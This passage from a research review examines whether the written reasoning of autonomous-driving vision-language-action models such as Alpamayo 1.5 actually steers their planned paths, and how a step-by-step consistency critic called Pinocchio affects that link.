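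The test may be unfair to Alpamayo. The researchers judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car's starting position, and both of the Alpamayo examples they show are small nudges around obstacles. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right within its lane can still end up several metres to the left. A car may also have returned to the centre of its lane by the end of the path. The result shows that the text is a poor guide to which side the car will end up on, but not that the car failed to nudge as stated.

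Manalu and colleagues also removed the object that a model had given as its reason from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new text never referred to the removed object as if it were still there, so the models' reasons did depend on what the cameras showed.

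The path did not always follow the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

### One scene in which the text had no effect

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict both studies. They chose a real recording from the nuScenes dataset in which the car accelerates through a green light. They then gave Alpamayo 1.5 five different reasons, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. All five produced nearly the same path.

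The researchers repeated the test with the camera images hidden, with the record of the car's recent motion hidden, and with both hidden. The text still did not affect Alpamayo 1.5's path. OpenREAD, another driving model, followed the text only when the images were hidden.

The probe covers one scene, and the researchers show its results in plots instead of measured distances. They present it as proof that such a case exists. The same paper also gives some evidence that text can affect Alpamayo 1.5. When 1,000 prompts described an imagined change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, the path shifted meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8% of cases and stayed essentially unchanged in 34%. However, those descriptions were part of the prompt, not the model's own reasoning.

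### What could reconcile the results

The difference between a 20-metre effect and a half-metre one comes largely from how the researchers measured it. Nguyen and colleagues' 20.1 m built up over many plans, while Manalu and colleagues changed one plan at a time. A fairer comparison uses single plans from both studies. If extra braking at a constant rate a lasts for time t, the car falls behind by

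s = ½at².

In the simulator, a loss of 0.39 m after two seconds implies extra braking of about 0.2 m/s². On real footage, the largest shift in Alpamayo 1.5's endpoint was 2.09 m after 6.4 seconds. If braking caused the whole shift, the extra braking would be about 0.1 m/s². The two effects are similar in size, and the one on real footage is smaller, as Nguyen and colleagues expected. The comparison is rough because some of Manalu and colleagues' edits changed the steering.

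The single-scene probe is harder to explain. Clear visual evidence could have overruled the text, but Alpamayo 1.5 braked on Nguyen and colleagues' urban street, which was also empty with a green light. Visual evidence also cannot explain why the path did not respond to the text when the images were hidden. The new text may never have properly reached the action module. Chembu and colleagues do not describe re-inserting the model's own text as a control, so this possibility remains open. Because the probe covers one scene without measurements, it should count for less than consistent effects across hundreds of scenes.

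Alpamayo's text may control speed better than steering. Nguyen and colleagues found clear effects on speed, the only thing they tested, while the weakest results on real footage involve left and right. In the TRUST experiment, correcting Alpamayo 1.5's text also led to more braking. A direct test would separately edit what the text says about speed and direction in the same scenes, then check whether the path changed to match.

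Another team measured low overlap between text and action directions inside Alpamayo. Their finding is compatible with these results because they kept the words fixed.

### Rewarding agreement between text and driving

Both intervention studies found that the meaning of the text affected Alpamayo 1.5 more consistently than R1. They link this to reinforcement learning, which was not used to train the released version of R1. Manalu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger VLM and more training data. Alpamayo 1.5's training may have strengthened the text's influence, but the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

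In *Alpamayo-R1*, the driving model first learns from annotated examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good reasoning, a good path, and consistency between the two. A large reasoning model judges the reasoning. The paper reports that this training improved the reasoning score by 45% and consistency by 37%.

A model can earn a consistency reward by changing its path to fit its text or by changing its text to fit a path it would have planned anyway. The reward is the same in both cases, but only the first requires the text to influence the driving. When consistency improves, researchers therefore still need an intervention, such as changing the text and checking whether the path changes, to show that the text controls the driving.

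Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward also weakens causal reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 correctly answered 36.9% of their questions about cause and effect in traffic, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a VLM from the family that Alpamayo builds on, correctly answered 70.6%. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the VLM it builds on. They suggest that tying reasoning to ordinary driving penalises correct reasoning about unusual situations.

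The evidence for that explanation is weak because it comes from three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained one of them with a different reward. Alpamayo scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. This suggests that, besides any loss of understanding, its answers were biased or were in a format the scoring program could not read.

### Better driving without better reasons

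Foutter and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning changed Alpamayo's reasoning. They took 200 samples from a public validation set and compared the model's output before and after training. An annotator judged whether the text had changed in substance and whether each version fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded whether the path from before or after training was closer to the human driver's.

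The path's sideways position improved most reliably when the text also improved. But the path often improved when the text stayed equally good, stayed equally wrong or got worse. The researchers call the connection between better text and better driving inconclusive.

This shows that a reward for good driving cannot be relied on to correct the reasons the model writes. The path may still depend on the text, since training could teach the action module to carry out the same sentence more accurately, improving the path without changing the sentence.

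### A critic that checks every step

Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues' critic, checks the reasoning as well as its match with the path. It works with a planner that writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a named manoeuvre z₃, and then outputs a path a with 24 points over six seconds. With o for the camera image, the consistency of one output is

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a),

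where each R is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if they are not. A single failure makes the product zero.

Suppose a planner's text correctly describes a cyclist ahead, gives the cyclist's need for room as the reason to act, and names the manoeuvre "yield", but the planned path keeps the same speed. The first three checks pass and the last two fail, so F is 0. The last check catches cases where the named manoeuvre is vague enough to fit the path, but the path does not do what the justification calls for.

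If the checks are perfect, a planner that is faithful in Foutter and colleagues' strict sense passes all of them, but a planner that computes its path without using its text can pass them too. Passing therefore does not prove that a planner is faithful. In ORION, for example, the text usually agreed with the driving, although the meaning of the text did not guide the driving.

To train the critic, the researchers collected 40,000 outputs, half of them altered to include likely contradictions, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. A smaller VLM learned to predict these labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. The second check in Gemini's instructions compares the justification with the image instead of the scene description, so the link between the description and the justification is only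 partly checked.

Reinforcement learning then trained the planner with the reward

r = −(average path error in metres) + Σ log p_k + r_format,

where p_k is the critic's estimated probability that link k is consistent, and r_format is 1 for correctly formatted output and −10 otherwise. If the critic gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one falls to 0.1, the sum is −2.72. One clear contradiction therefore costs as much as 2.2 m of extra path error.

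### What the critic improved

The researchers trained the planner on US driving and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with four other rewards, including the two in the table below. One depended only on path error. For the other, a general VLM compared the planner's reasoning and driving with a reference answer, a method based on Alpamayo's training. The table shows the percentage of outputs that Gemini judged to pass each check.

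| Check | Path error only | VLM judge | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the image | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits the scene | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Manoeuvre follows from the justification | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path carries out the manoeuvre | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are Pinocchio's percentage-point leads over the VLM judge and the path-error reward in the last row. Pinocchio did better on the two checks that involve the path and worse on the two that depend on understanding the scene. Its average path error was 4.32 m, compared with 4.28 m for the VLM judge and 4.17 m for the path-error reward.

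Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so the 4-point gain may partly reflect the planner learning what Gemini accepts. The 18-point gain is less surprising, since the path-error reward did not depend on the text. Even so, that reward alone raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 27.7% to 43.4%.

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the planner detected unusual dangers. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a car driving the wrong way, to each of 66 German scenes. An output counted as a full success only if the text and the path both responded to the hazard and were consistent with each other. The planner trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, a reported 1.6-fold improvement. This difference, about five scenes compared with three, could easily be due to chance.

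The gap is larger for the paths alone. The Pinocchio planner's path responded suitably in 31.8% of the scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5's. However, the two planners were trained differently, so the critic may not be the cause of the gap. The lead was smaller over a planner trained from the same starting model with the path-error reward, whose path responded suitably in 24.2% of the scenes.

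The hazard test changed the image, so it could not show whether the text caused the response. Another reward that Foutter and colleagues tried came closer to an intervention on the text, because it favoured outputs whose path became less probable when reasoning for a different manoeuvre replaced the planner's own. Only 43.9% of outputs from the planner trained with this reward passed all five checks, hardly more than with the path-error reward. This low consistency score does not mean the reward failed to give the text more control. Testing that would require replacing the trained planners' text and measuring how their paths changed, which the researchers do not report doing for any planner.
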